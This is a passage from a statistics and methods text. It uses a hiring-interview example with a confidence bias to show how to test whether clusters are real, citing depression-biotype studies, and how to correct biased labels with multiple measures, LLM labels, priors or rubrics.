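The firm could test whether the clusters recur by clustering 500 applicants from one year and 500 from the next, then classifying the same people with each year's cluster centres. In the ten-rating example, the two sets of centres would agree on roughly 96 per cent of them, because the halo dominates the ratings in both years. This agreement rules out a fluke of sampling, but it would be just as high even if the applicants did not form groups.

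The firm learns more by changing the interviewers. Suppose a second interviewer rates the same applicants on the same form. If all interviewers form the same overall impression of an applicant, for instance because they all respond to confidence, 86 per cent of applicants will stay in the same cluster. If each interviewer forms an unrelated impression, only 55 per cent will, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. So changing interviewers can reveal a halo that varies from one interviewer to the next, but not one they all share.

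### Measures the clustering did not use

To find out what the clusters track, the firm should compare them on a reference measure of the target and on each unintended trait it suspects. Suppose the overall impression in the example reflects only the applicant's confidence, which the software measures exactly. Suppose also that 100 randomly chosen applicants do a trial week of technical work, and that random error again makes up half the variance in the results.

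| Measure | Gap between the two clusters (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.37 |
| Trial result | 0.32 |
| Technical skill (trial result corrected for random error) | 0.46 |

Membership therefore indicates confidence about three times as strongly as it indicates technical skill. With 100 trials, the corrected gap in skill could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 1.0, but even the top of that range is below the 1.37 gap in confidence. This comparison applies the discriminant check to a cluster's name, and it needs the same correction for unreliable measures.

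The interviewer's overall competence score would not work as a reference measure. It is separate from the ten scales, but the same impression affects both, so the score would agree with the clusters whatever they stood for.

The firm can then cluster applicants of nearly equal confidence again to see whether any differences remain. In the example, the division into high and low marks mostly disappears. The applicants still vary in technical skill and in skill with people, and the average technical mark now correlates 0.79 with technical skill. Because the two skills vary equally, k-means with two clusters would split the applicants in a different direction from one sample to the next. With four clusters, it would separate high from low on each skill.

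The bands of confidence have to be narrow. If the firm used fifths, the most confident fifth would still range from fairly confident people to extremely confident ones. Confidence would account for 38 per cent of the variance in average marks within that fifth, and k-means would again divide people by their average. An unreliable measure of confidence causes the same problem in every band, just as it does when researchers control for a trait in a regression.

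If the original clusters still appear within every band, they reflect something besides confidence. That could be the target trait or another unintended one, so the firm still has to compare the clusters with the trial results.

### Circular validation

Significant differences on the ten ratings do not validate two clusters that k-means formed from those ratings. K-means forms clusters so that the ratings differ between them, but the usual test assumes that the analyst defined the groups without looking at the ratings. With the example's 500 applicants, each comparison would give a t-statistic of about 15, and values above 2 usually count as significant. The differences would be just as significant if the data contained no groups.

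Holding out half the applicants does not help. The analyst has to assign the held-out applicants to clusters by their ratings, so their ratings will differ between clusters too.

A variable can also influence the clusters without being a feature. If the firm keeps only the scales that correlate with trial results, the resulting clusters will tend to differ in trial results among the same applicants, even if the correlations arose by chance. The firm would have to test the clusters on applicants whose data weren't used to choose the scales. This kind of circularity is central to a dispute about whether brain scans reveal subtypes of depression.

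### Four proposed subtypes of depression

People with depression can have very different symptoms, and researchers have long suspected that the diagnosis covers several disorders. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, proposed four subtypes, or "biotypes". They scanned people at rest using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain, and measured how closely activity in each pair of 258 regions rose and fell together. This gave over 33,000 connectivity features per person.

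Clustering all those features could easily have sorted patients by something irrelevant. As *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains, sex, age or brain size might overshadow differences between subtypes, much as a halo overshadows differences in skill. Drysdale and colleagues therefore used symptoms to guide the analysis of 220 patients:

1. They kept connectivity features that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms on a standard depression scale.
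2. They applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of features and the weighted sum of symptoms that correlate most highly with each other. This gave each patient two connectivity scores, one related to anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and the other to anxiety.
3. They clustered the patients on those two scores. They chose four clusters because that number gave the highest ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them, while leaving enough patients in each.

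Only these 220 people shaped the clusters, though the paper is often quoted with its full sample of 1,188. The rest mostly served to train and test classifiers that distinguish patients from healthy people. In a replication set of 125 patients and 352 healthy people, the classifiers were right 86 per cent of the time. That is evidence that the scans carry information about depression, but such a classifier could be this accurate whether patients formed four groups or none.

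Drysdale and colleagues also scanned 50 patients again after four to six weeks, and 90 per cent stayed in the same biotype. This is good evidence that a patient's scores are fairly stable, but stable scores would also keep most patients on the same side of an arbitrary line.

The strongest evidence about what the clusters stand for comes from a treatment that was not used to form them. Over five weeks, 124 patients received transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to stimulate part of the brain. The table shows how many improved by more than a quarter on the depression scale.

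| Biotype | Patients treated | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
| 2 | 16 | 4 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 41 | 25 (61.0%) |
| 4 | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, and they could matter to doctors even if the biotypes were only regions of a continuum.

### The same method on other patients

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They selected 150 of 37,675 connectivity features and found canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 between these features and symptoms, which look impressive.

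They then repeated the whole procedure 1,999 times, each time shuffling the symptoms among the patients so that symptoms and scans were no longer matched. In 64 per cent of these runs, the first correlation was at least as high as the one from the unshuffled data. With so many features to choose from and so few patients, the method can produce a near-perfect correlation from unrelated data. Because the standard formula for testing the analysis as a whole ignores the selection of features, it gave a p-value below 0.0001. The p-value calculated from the shuffled runs was 0.99.

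Dinga and colleagues also divided the patients into ten parts, fitted the analysis on nine and measured the correlations in the tenth. The correlations in the tenth part averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

They applied the single-group test to the clusters by simulating samples of 187 from one normal distribution with the same covariance as their two connectivity scores, then clustering each sample in the same way. Three clusters were best in the real data, with a silhouette of 0.34, but the simulated samples often had silhouettes at least as high (p = 0.19). The result was similar for the variance ratio that Drysdale's team had used to choose four clusters (p = 0.45).

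Their clusters did not recur either. Leaving out a single patient and repeating every step could noticeably change the scores and the cluster assignments. Drysdale's team had tested stability by resampling the patients' finished scores, which could not reveal instability in the steps that produced them.

### How much this settles

Dinga and colleagues did not show that the original biotypes were spurious. Drysdale's patients were all in a depressive episode and had failed to respond to at least two drugs. In Dinga's Dutch sample, a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 18 per cent were in remission when scanned. The two teams also used different symptom scales, and Dinga's team had to correct for four study sites.

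The Dutch connectivity scores had no measurable relationship with symptoms in new patients, so they were probably mostly noise. Finding no clusters in them is also weak evidence about whether patients would form groups on scores that did track symptoms.

The criticism of the method does not depend on those differences. Canonical correlations can be extremely high even when the variables have no real relationship, and an analysis can produce a "best" number of clusters even when the data contain no groups. Drysdale's team had not tested whether their data could have come from a single continuous distribution. Dinga and colleagues conclude that the evidence was too weak to favor any number of biotypes over none, which seems right. They also acknowledge indirect support for a link between brain and symptoms, because when Drysdale's team used scans to assign biotypes to patients left out of the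 original clustering, those patients had similar symptom profiles.

The response to magnetic stimulation is compatible with either view. If the chance of improvement changes smoothly across the two connectivity scores, any division into regions will produce groups with different rates of improvement. In that case, dividing people discards information, and two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a boundary could receive predictions of 80 and 20 per cent. The most useful test would have compared the biotypes with the two continuous scores as predictors of improvement. Drysdale and colleagues instead reported that adding the biotype to a set of connectivity features raised accuracy from 78 to 90 per cent. This suggests the biotype added information, but the continuous scores it was based on might have added more.

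Later studies have not converged on four subtypes.

- Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three, using scans, questionnaires and other biological measures from 67 patients and 67 controls.
- *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six among 801 patients. Its scores came from an existing theory of brain circuits, and the groups differed in symptoms, behavioural tests and response to several treatments.
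- A Chinese-led team found two in scans of 1,148 patients and 1,079 healthy people, as HMP Global Learning Network reported. Applied Radiology's *Brain Imaging Identifies Depression Subtypes* quotes the senior researcher, Mingrui Xia, calling them reproducible.

These studies used different features and methods, so the numbers do not strictly contradict one another, and none is a direct replication of the original four. But if patients vary continuously, different studies would probably divide the range in different places. *Parsing altered gray matter morphology of depression* avoids this problem by describing each patient as a mixture of four overlapping factors instead of assigning each patient to one group.

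### A validity protocol for text embeddings

The same questions arise when researchers cluster documents by their embeddings. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises distance between embeddings as a measure of novelty and proposes a protocol for validating such measures. Under this protocol, researchers first define the trait, list the nuisances that might contaminate it, and collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then design a score that reduces the influence of the nuisances, and report evidence on up to five "validity cards".

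| Card | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the score stay the same after small changes, such as a different embedding model? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an independent measure of the trait? |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | How much of the score do the nuisances explain, and does the score predict human labels better than they do alone? |
| Known groups | Does it separate the experts' high and low examples? |
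| Prediction | Is it related to later outcomes as theory would suggest? |

The protocol is for continuous scores, so none of its cards includes a check that groups exist. Anyone who uses it for clusters needs to add a test of whether the data form a single group.

To demonstrate two of the cards, Li and colleagues trained a model to estimate from an embedding whether a Reddit comment expresses gratitude. Eight versions of the score, with different encoders and text processing, agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). But a summary of each comment's topic, calculated from word frequencies, explained 78 per cent of the variance in the score, while length and style explained only 2 per cent. Topic, length and style together predicted the human labels with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to 0.983.

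Li and colleagues take the 78 per cent as a sign that nuisances largely account for the score. That is doubtful here because a summary of word frequencies also captures how people express gratitude, as in "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", which are among their highest-scoring comments. When the measure of a nuisance also picks up the target, this test cannot distinguish contamination from a correct answer. The firm would make the same mistake if its "confidence" measure counted every time an applicant described an achievement.

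Their review of 17 influential papers, each proposing a computational measure of a social trait, is more persuasive. Eleven papers reported rigorous evidence of reliability, but none fully demonstrated discriminant validity, and six did not examine it. Only one showed convergence with an independent measure. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, since Li and colleagues suggest that a future review should have several people code the papers independently.

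### Subtracting a neutral version

Li and colleagues also propose *counterfactual neutralisation*. A language model rewrites each document to remove the trait while keeping everything else, and the researcher subtracts the score of the rewritten version:

estimated trait = f(original embedding) − f(neutralised embedding)

where f is the scoring rule. For novelty, the rewrite would drop a paper's claims to novelty but keep its topic. If topic adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels. A researcher who wanted clusters could subtract the embeddings themselves and cluster the differences.

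The paper doesn't test this method, which may fail for three reasons. The nuisance cancels only if its effect simply adds to the score, which is not true of cosine similarity, a common measure based on the angle between two embeddings. The rewrite must also change only the trait, which is as hard to ensure here as in paired edits. Finally, the method assumes that removing words can remove the trait, but deleting a paper's claims to novelty may leave its new idea in place.

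### When documents cluster by source

*The Proxy Presumption* contains no clustering experiments, but *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) shows that texts can cluster by a nuisance variable, such as their source. Its opening example runs k-means on the embeddings of a combined set of American senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills. Some clusters contained mostly tweets and others mostly bill summaries, even when both covered the same subject.

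Fan and colleagues ran their main tests on newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that already had labels from a set of 21 policy topics, such as education. They left these labels out of the clustering, then used them to test what the clusters meant. They measured *purity*, how far each cluster contains a single topic, and the *adjusted Rand index*, which measures agreement between clusters and topics on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

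They then used *LEACE* (2023) to remove the source from the embeddings and clustered again. LEACE changes embeddings as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute. Afterwards, bills and newspaper articles have the same average embedding. This resembles clustering within levels of a trait, except that all the documents are clustered at once.

| Documents | Embedding model | Purity before | Purity after | Rand index before | Rand index after |
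|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | GIST-small | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Bills and newspapers | E5-large | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Orders and newspapers | MXB-large | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Orders and newspapers | E5-small | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three sources | GIST-small | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

All ten embedding models improved on every combination of sources, though some improved very little. Even the best clusters remained a rough guide to topic, so anyone who named them after policy areas would often be wrong.

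A test on Swiss court summaries shows why removal can help so much. The first principal component of the embeddings separated German texts from French ones almost exactly. With one model, a search for the matching summary in the other language ranked the correct one first 18 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent after Fan and colleagues removed language from the embeddings. Across their datasets of paired documents, the improvement tended to be greater where the first component accounted for more of the variance (a correlation of 0.79).

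To remove a nuisance, the researcher has to know what it is and have every document labeled for it. Removing source information did not help with a collection of news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had supplied only a few articles. If sources cover different topics, removing source information can also remove some information about topic. Fan and colleagues tested two of the trained erasers on other retrieval and similarity tasks and found no general loss of quality, but those tasks might not reveal damage to information about a particular trait.

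### What to do with each result

| Finding | What it supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The clusters separate no better than simulated data from a single group | There is no evidence of separate groups, though the underlying scores may still be useful | Use the continuous scores, or describe the clusters as convenient bands |
| They separate better than data from one normal distribution | The data are not one normal cloud | Simulate again with the real distribution of each variable, and look for gaps |
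| They recur in new cases with the same raters | The pattern is not a fluke of the sample | Have new raters score the same cases |
| They disappear with new raters | The clusters reflect individual raters' impressions | Average several raters before clustering again |
| They recur with new raters | The raters respond to something they all notice | Compare the clusters on measures left out of the clustering |
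| They differ on the variables that formed them | Nothing about existence or meaning | Find a measure that played no part in the clustering or in choosing its features |
| Membership predicts an unintended trait better than the target | The clusters mainly sort cases by that trait | Change the name, and cluster again within narrow levels of the trait |
| Membership predicts the target better, and the clusters survive within levels of each suspected trait | The clusters carry information about the target | Check whether a continuous score predicts the target even better |
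| Membership predicts neither | The clusters reflect noise or a trait nobody has measured | Do not name them or use them for decisions |

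## Correcting for a contaminated label

If tests show that the firm's model mostly measures confidence, the firm can't fix it with the interview scores alone. Every correction requires other information, such as another kind of measurement, published research or an expert's list of criteria. If that information is wrong, the correction can do more harm than good.

### Why the ratings are not enough

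Suppose the firm does not know the weights in its rating equation:

rating = aT + bU + e

Let ρ be the correlation between competence (T) and confidence (U). If two interviewers rate every applicant and the software measures confidence exactly, the firm can calculate two correlations.

- Between a rating and confidence: aρ + b = 0.68
- Between the two interviewers: a² + 2abρ + b² = 0.79

That gives two equations for three unknowns. More applicants would make the 0.68 and the 0.79 more precise, but would not add a third equation. The firm can assume a wide range of values for ρ and always find weights that fit:

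a = 0.57 / √(1 − ρ²) and b = 0.68 − aρ

Once the firm assumes a value for ρ, it can correct its labels by subtracting bU from every rating, then retrain the model that uses the written test and the confidence measure. The last column of the table shows how well the retrained model would really do, given that the true ρ is 0.3.

| Assumed ρ | Weight on competence (a) | Bonus for confidence (b) | Implied correlation of rating with competence | Retrained model's actual correlation with competence |
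|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.77 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

All five rows fit the ratings equally well. The bottom row is the same as making no correction. Any assumption between 0 and 0.77 improves on that, so a rough guess can help. But if the firm wrongly assumes that confident people are less competent, it subtracts too much and ends up with a much worse model than it started with.

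### Three measures of one trait

A firm can avoid guessing if it has three suitable measures. Suppose that each one reflects a single common factor plus its own error, and that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to one another. A measure's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, and similarly for the other pairs. Multiplying two of these correlations and dividing by the third leaves λ₁², which gives

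loading of measure 1 = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃)

The table applies the formula to an interview rating, whose true correlation with competence is 0.75.

| Measures 1, 2 and 3 | r₁₂ | r₁₃ | r₂₃ | Result for the interview rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview rating, written test, trial result | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Three interviewers' ratings | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Two interviewers' ratings, written test | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

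The first row gives the right answer even though the interview rating is contaminated. Confidence does not affect the errors in the test or the trial, so the common factor of these three measures is competence.

The three interviewers share a halo, so their common factor is the impression they all form, 0.6T + 0.5U. The 0.89 correctly estimates how well one rating reflects that impression. But the impression correlates only 0.84 with competence, so one rating's correlation with competence is still 0.89 × 0.84, or 0.75. Replacing one interviewer with the written test does not help, because the other two still share the halo. It also understates the test's loading, at 0.46 instead of 0.55, even though the test is the only one of the three measures that is free of the halo.

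With suitable measures, the firm can also find the missing ρ. In the first row, the formula recovers the written test's true loading of 0.55. Dividing the test's correlation with confidence, 0.16, by that loading gives a ρ of about 0.30, so the firm can pick the correct row of the earlier table. With only 100 trial weeks, though, the rating's estimated loading has a standard error of about 0.08, so the firm could not reliably tell 0.75 from 0.89.

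Three measures also can't be used to check the assumption, because the formula uses all three of their correlations to find the three loadings. Three interviewers who share a halo therefore fit as well as three independent measures. A fourth measure allows a check. If all four reflect one factor, r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. For two interviewers plus the test and the trial, the products are 0.31 and 0.22, so something besides that factor must connect the two interviewers. For four interviewers with the same halo, both products are 0.62, so the check does not detect the halo.

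### Several imperfect labels and no reference measure

The same reasoning applies to categorical labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses it for studies in which social scientists have several language models label documents and then use the labels in a regression.

Suppose one interviewer says "competent" about 90 per cent of competent applicants and 20 per cent of the rest. With the label coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the firm could replace it with

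adjusted label = (label − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

A yes becomes 1.14 and a no becomes −0.29. No applicant's adjusted label is right, but the labels average 1 among competent applicants and 0 among the others. The firm can therefore use them to estimate averages and regression coefficients without bias.

The firm does not know the 90 and 20 per cent, but it can estimate them from how often three or more labels agree, provided their errors are independent once the true category is known. Egami and Shin then combine the adjusted labels (M₁, M₂ and M₃) as

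M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

This combination has the same averages of 1 and 0, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates largely cancel out.

They first tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements, where the errors were independent by construction. With three labels, a majority vote gave a biased coefficient, and its 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value in only 1.8 per cent of 500 runs, compared with 94.8 per cent for the new method. Even with 15 labels, the majority vote's interval contained the true value only 54 per cent of the time.

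The second test used real labels from three language models for 1,412 online complaints in China, so nobody knew whether the errors were independent. Experts had also labelled every complaint, and the table compares each method's estimate of one regression coefficient with the estimate from the experts' labels.

| Labels used | Coefficient | Intervals containing the experts' value |
|---|---|---|
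| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | |
| One language model at a time | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15 to 57% |
| Three language models, new method | −0.84 | 86% |
| Language models plus 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The new method did much better than any single model, but its intervals were too narrow, presumably because the models made some of the same mistakes. Egami and Shin cite research showing that language models' errors are correlated even when the true label is held constant.

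They suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts. Measures that probably share errors can also go into one group, as long as there are three groups whose errors are independent of one another. The firm would put all its interviewers in one group, the written test in another and the trial week in a third.

The method also works with shared errors if researchers have recorded what causes them. The firm has recorded confidence, but this solves its problem only if competence is a yes/no trait, in which case the method can estimate the share of applicants who are competent at each level of confidence. With numerical ratings, the three-measure formula correctly gives 0.78 for the correlation between rating and competence among equally confident people. But it can't show whether more confident people have higher average ratings because they are more competent or because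 interviewers give them a bonus for confidence.

### Correcting thousands of ratings with 100 trials

The bottom row of the table on Chinese complaints used a different method, which needs a reference measure for a random sample of cases. Its simplest version estimates an average:

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (reference measure − prediction) in the sample

If the firm's model underrates reserved applicants by 0.2 on average, the trial weeks will show the gap and the second term will add it back. The correction does not depend on why the predictions are wrong. Egami and Shin discuss several variants, including *design-based supervised learning* and *prediction-powered inference*, and recommend collecting at least a few expert labels when there is serious doubt that the errors are independent.

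The same idea can improve the firm's predictions for individuals. In the earlier example with 20 features, training on 100 trial weeks gave a correlation of about 0.53 with competence, and training on several thousand interviews gave 0.60. The firm can combine the two sources:

1. Train a model on the interview scores as before.
2. Train a second model, with the same 20 features, to predict the software's measure of confidence.
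3. For the 100 applicants with trials, regress the trial result on the two models' predictions.
4. Use the two weights from that regression to calculate a corrected score for everyone.

The interviews have already determined how to combine the 20 features, so the trials have to determine only two weights. By the same approximation as before, the expected correlation with competence is

0.71 × √(0.5 / (0.5 + 3/96)) = 0.69

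which is slightly better than training on 500 trial weeks alone (0.67). The firm would expect to give the interview model a weight of about 1.67 and predicted confidence a weight of about −0.83, so the correction removes the bonus.

This works so well because only competence and confidence affect the invented ratings. If interviewers also favoured people from their own university, the two weights could not remove that preference. Each further trait would need its own measure and weight. The trial must also be free of the interviewers' biases, or the regression will leave part of the bonus in place.

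### Using published error rates

An organisation without a reference measure may still know something about how its labels go wrong. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) turn such knowledge into a statistical model. They treat the true outcome as unobserved, write one equation for how it arises and another for how it produces the recorded label, and estimate both together. For any number the data can't determine, the researcher supplies a *prior*, a range of plausible values.

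Their main example is diabetes. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed, especially those without health insurance, so a model trained on diagnoses will underestimate uninsured people's risk. According to published estimates, 16 per cent of insured Americans with diabetes and 29 per cent of uninsured ones were undiagnosed.

Mikhaeil and colleagues assume that everyone has some underlying severity of diabetes, that people above a threshold have the disease, and that doctors diagnose it only above a second, higher threshold. They also assume that nobody receives a false diagnosis. The correction is the distance between the two thresholds on the log-odds scale. If 14 per cent of people have diabetes, the correction is 0.21 when doctors miss about 16 per cent of cases and 0.38 when they miss about 29 per cent.

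They tested it on an American health survey that recorded both diagnoses and blood sugar. Ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, especially for uninsured people when insurance was one of the inputs. The corrected model's predictions were close to those of a model trained on the blood tests, and both had an average log score of −0.324. The ordinary regressions scored −0.333, where closer to zero is better. Accuracy rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 per cent, but it is a poor guide here because most people don't have diabetes.

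The 16 and 29 per cent were estimated from blood tests, but the corrected model used only these two published figures, not anyone's individual result. They came from the same national survey as the test data, in overlapping years, so they probably suited those data better than figures from another population would have. The firm could do something similar if it found a good experiment on how much interviewers reward confidence, although the figure might differ for its own interviewers.

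#### When the prior supplies the answer

The other example in Mikhaeil and colleagues' paper is much less convincing as evidence that the method works. It uses the artificial population from earlier, in which policing and offending both raise arrests. Let α be the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ the effect of offending on arrests, and β the link between policing and offending. The arrest records reveal only the total

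α + βγ

If α and γ are both 0.4 and β is 0.2, the total is 0.48. The total would also be 0.48 if policing had no link with offending and a direct effect of 0.48. So we can't tell from the records whether a district has more crime or more police.

In the simulation, the corrected model predicted offending better than ordinary regressions did, whatever the value of β, and its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. But Mikhaeil and colleagues centred the priors for β and γ on the true values, which nobody would know in a real city. When they gave the model wrong values, its accuracy fell, and with the wrong β its errors again depended on neighbourhood.

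They acknowledge that predictions of crime from arrests will always reflect prior assumptions about crime. Unlike an ordinary regression, the method lets researchers vary β and see how much the predictions change. If a modest change in β would change whom a court detains, the court should not rely on the predictions.

### Whether to equalise the groups

Another approach is to collect several measures of the target, estimate what they have in common, and train on that. If the measures work better for some groups than for others, a researcher can give each measure the same loading for everyone or estimate separate loadings and averages for each group. Kraus and Kern study this choice in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*. In the models they describe, separate estimates put each group on its own scale, so the scores show no average difference between groups.

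In the simulations of health risk, the models that used one scale for everyone had smaller errors within groups and better-calibrated risk scores. This partly reflects the simulation's design. The target, latent health, depended partly on health costs, which differed between the groups, so the groups really did differ in health and equalising them removed correct information. If the whole difference had come from biased measures, equalising might have done better.

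The firm faces the same choice. If it adjusted its ratings so that confident and reserved applicants had equal averages, it would remove the real difference in competence along with the bonus for confidence. This amounts to assuming that ρ is zero, and the retrained model would correlate 0.51 with competence instead of the possible 0.59. Equalising groups may look neutral, but it also assumes something about how they differ.

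### Calibrating against measures without the bias

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to measure a bias by comparing the recorded outcome with other measures that the bias does not affect. One of their examples is the cost of natural disasters in American counties. Local officials report the damage, some perhaps more thoroughly than others. Satellite images also show some of the damage, and reporting practices can't affect them.

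The method assumes that

recorded outcome = true outcome + αA

where A is 1 if the bias is present and 0 if not, and α is its size. It has three steps.

1. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses the unaffected measures into a few numbers that describe the true situation.
2. A second network looks for differences in the recorded outcomes that those numbers do not explain, and gives each case a bias score.
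3. Each case with a high bias score is matched with the most similar cases that have a low one. The average difference in recorded outcome is the estimate of α.

The firm's unaffected measures might be the written test and the number of orders packed in a trial week. An interview score far above those of applicants with similar results would suggest a bonus.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues checked the method by adding a known bias to data from two randomised trials, one of job training and one of health insurance. The table gives the range of average estimates across four versions of the model, in standard deviations of the outcome.

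| Bias added | Estimate, job training | Estimate, health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 to 7.6 | 7.5 to 7.8 |

They describe the health-insurance estimates as accurate, but the method underestimated the largest bias by more than a fifth and overestimated the smallest by at least 70 per cent. A bias of 10 standard deviations would be obvious in a plot of the data, and even a bias of 1 is large. Subtracting the health-insurance estimate from a bias of 1 would still leave an error of 0.7 to 0.9 in the opposite direction. The method was usually closer to the true bias than the alternatives they tried, although a simple model based on background characteristics did better for the largest bias in the job-training data.

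The disaster data have no true losses to compare with. Each county's estimated bias is also an absolute difference, so random differences between counties count as bias, and the average would be above zero even if every county reported perfectly. Reporting bias was greatest for floods according to the paper's text, but for wildfires according to a figure caption.

Looking for measures free of the bias is still a good idea, because it gives the firm something specific to search for. The firm would have to be strict about what qualifies, because a supervisor who had seen the interview scores before marking the trial would pass the interviewers' bonus on to the trial marks meant to expose it.

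### Removing the trait from the inputs

The corrections so far adjust the label or the predictions. A developer can instead leave the label alone and make it harder for the model to learn the bias from its inputs. Dropping a feature can have this effect, as the theorem about leaving features out showed, but text rarely has a single column to drop. Isley and colleagues compared several ways of making the bias harder to learn, using their admissions data. They had added a bias in favour of men to the label, and almost everyone's gender could be predicted from the text embeddings.

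**Removing group information.** Researchers can transform the embeddings to make them unrelated to gender, which is called *orthogonalisation*. Isley and colleagues did not test this because they objected to what it implies. If the inputs are completely independent of gender, so is every decision based on them, and women will make up the same share of admitted students as of applicants. If the women who applied were better qualified on average, the method would put them at a disadvantage. This is the same mistake as setting ρ to zero, and it gives the same correlation of 0.51 in the firm's example.

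**Redaction.** The researchers neutralised the obvious cues to gender before they calculated the embeddings. This turns the male and female versions of an application into the same text, so a model trained on the redacted texts is certain to pass a paired-edit test. Passing doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because subtler patterns in what applicants wrote still carried much of the information about gender (the AUC of 0.81 reported earlier), and a model can use those patterns to reproduce the bias.

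**Averaging over edited versions.** The developer creates a male and a female version of each application, scores both, and uses a weighted average:

w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

Averaging also guarantees a difference of zero when someone edits only the gender cues. It worked better than redaction, but it selected considerably fewer women than the rubric described below, and the applicants it selected had weaker academic records. Gender had probably been a proxy for a quality that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed the small advantage this gave women but added no information about that quality.

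For the firm's two-feature model, averaging over confident and reserved versions has the same effect as dropping the confidence measure. The correlation with competence rises from 0.48 to 0.55. It falls short of the possible 0.59 because averaging discards the real information in confidence along with the bonus.

### Building the inputs from a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose choosing the model's inputs rather than trying to remove gender. They worked with the programme's admissions officers to list 396 things that should matter.

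| Part of the application | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academic record | 335 | Marks in calculus or microeconomics, honours, rank of the institution |
| Letters of recommendation | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned |
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, whether the essay answers the question |
| Work history | 8 | Years in each sector, seniority |

Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on every item, and people reviewed cases where these scores differed from human assessments. Isley and colleagues call the resulting list of numbers a *rubric embedding*. They trained a model to predict the biased label from it.

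The rubric model gave almost identical scores to male and female versions of an application, however much bias the researchers had added to the label. When the researchers selected the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, the rubric model's selections also had the most even balance of men and women and the highest original scores. That balance hardly changed as the label bias grew, whereas the model that used ordinary embeddings ended up selecting almost no women.

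Isley and colleagues explain this with a causal diagram. The officers base their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers. Once a model has the rubric items, an ordinary embedding can add very little information about the original score, but it can still add some about gender, which helps predict the biased label. This explains the earlier finding that adding embeddings to the rubric items improved predictions of the biased scores and worsened predictions of the original ones.

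#### How far the result carries over

The researchers created the bias themselves. It depended only on an applicant's gender and was unrelated to anything else in the application. A list of gender-neutral items should block this kind of bias best. Real interviewers may favour confident people in ways that involve the items too, such as giving a confident applicant more credit for the same work experience.

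The comparison also favours the rubric because the officers helped to write it and their original scores served as the truth. If the officers had overvalued degrees from famous universities, those scores would contain that preference. The rubric has an item for the institution's rank, so a model using it could learn the same preference and would look more accurate for doing so. The experiment shows that the rubric can recover the officers' judgement after somebody distorts it, but not whether that judgement was good.

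A model that uses a rubric still learns its weights from the label. Isley and colleagues give public service as an example. If women do more of it and the label is biased against women, the model will give public service too little weight, and qualified women will lose out even though gender is not an input. They saw little sign of this in their data. For the firm, an item such as "has given presentations" might get too much weight because confident people give more of them.

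The firm's managers can also put confidence back into the model through their choice of items, for example by including "communicates with authority". The scoring can do the same, since a language model that marks essays for clarity may respond to a confident tone. Comparing male and female versions would not reveal this, so the firm would need to compare pairs that differ in confidence.

Writing a rubric takes time and expert help, although Isley and colleagues point out that it makes decision-makers discuss which factors should count. A rubric can also give the model better information about the target, which no correction to the label can do. With the firm's unreliable written test, even perfect labels would bring the model only to 0.59. If a rubric raised the reliability of the firm's information about competence from 0.3 to 0.6, a model without the confidence measure would reach 0.77,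 even with the original ratings.

### Choosing a correction

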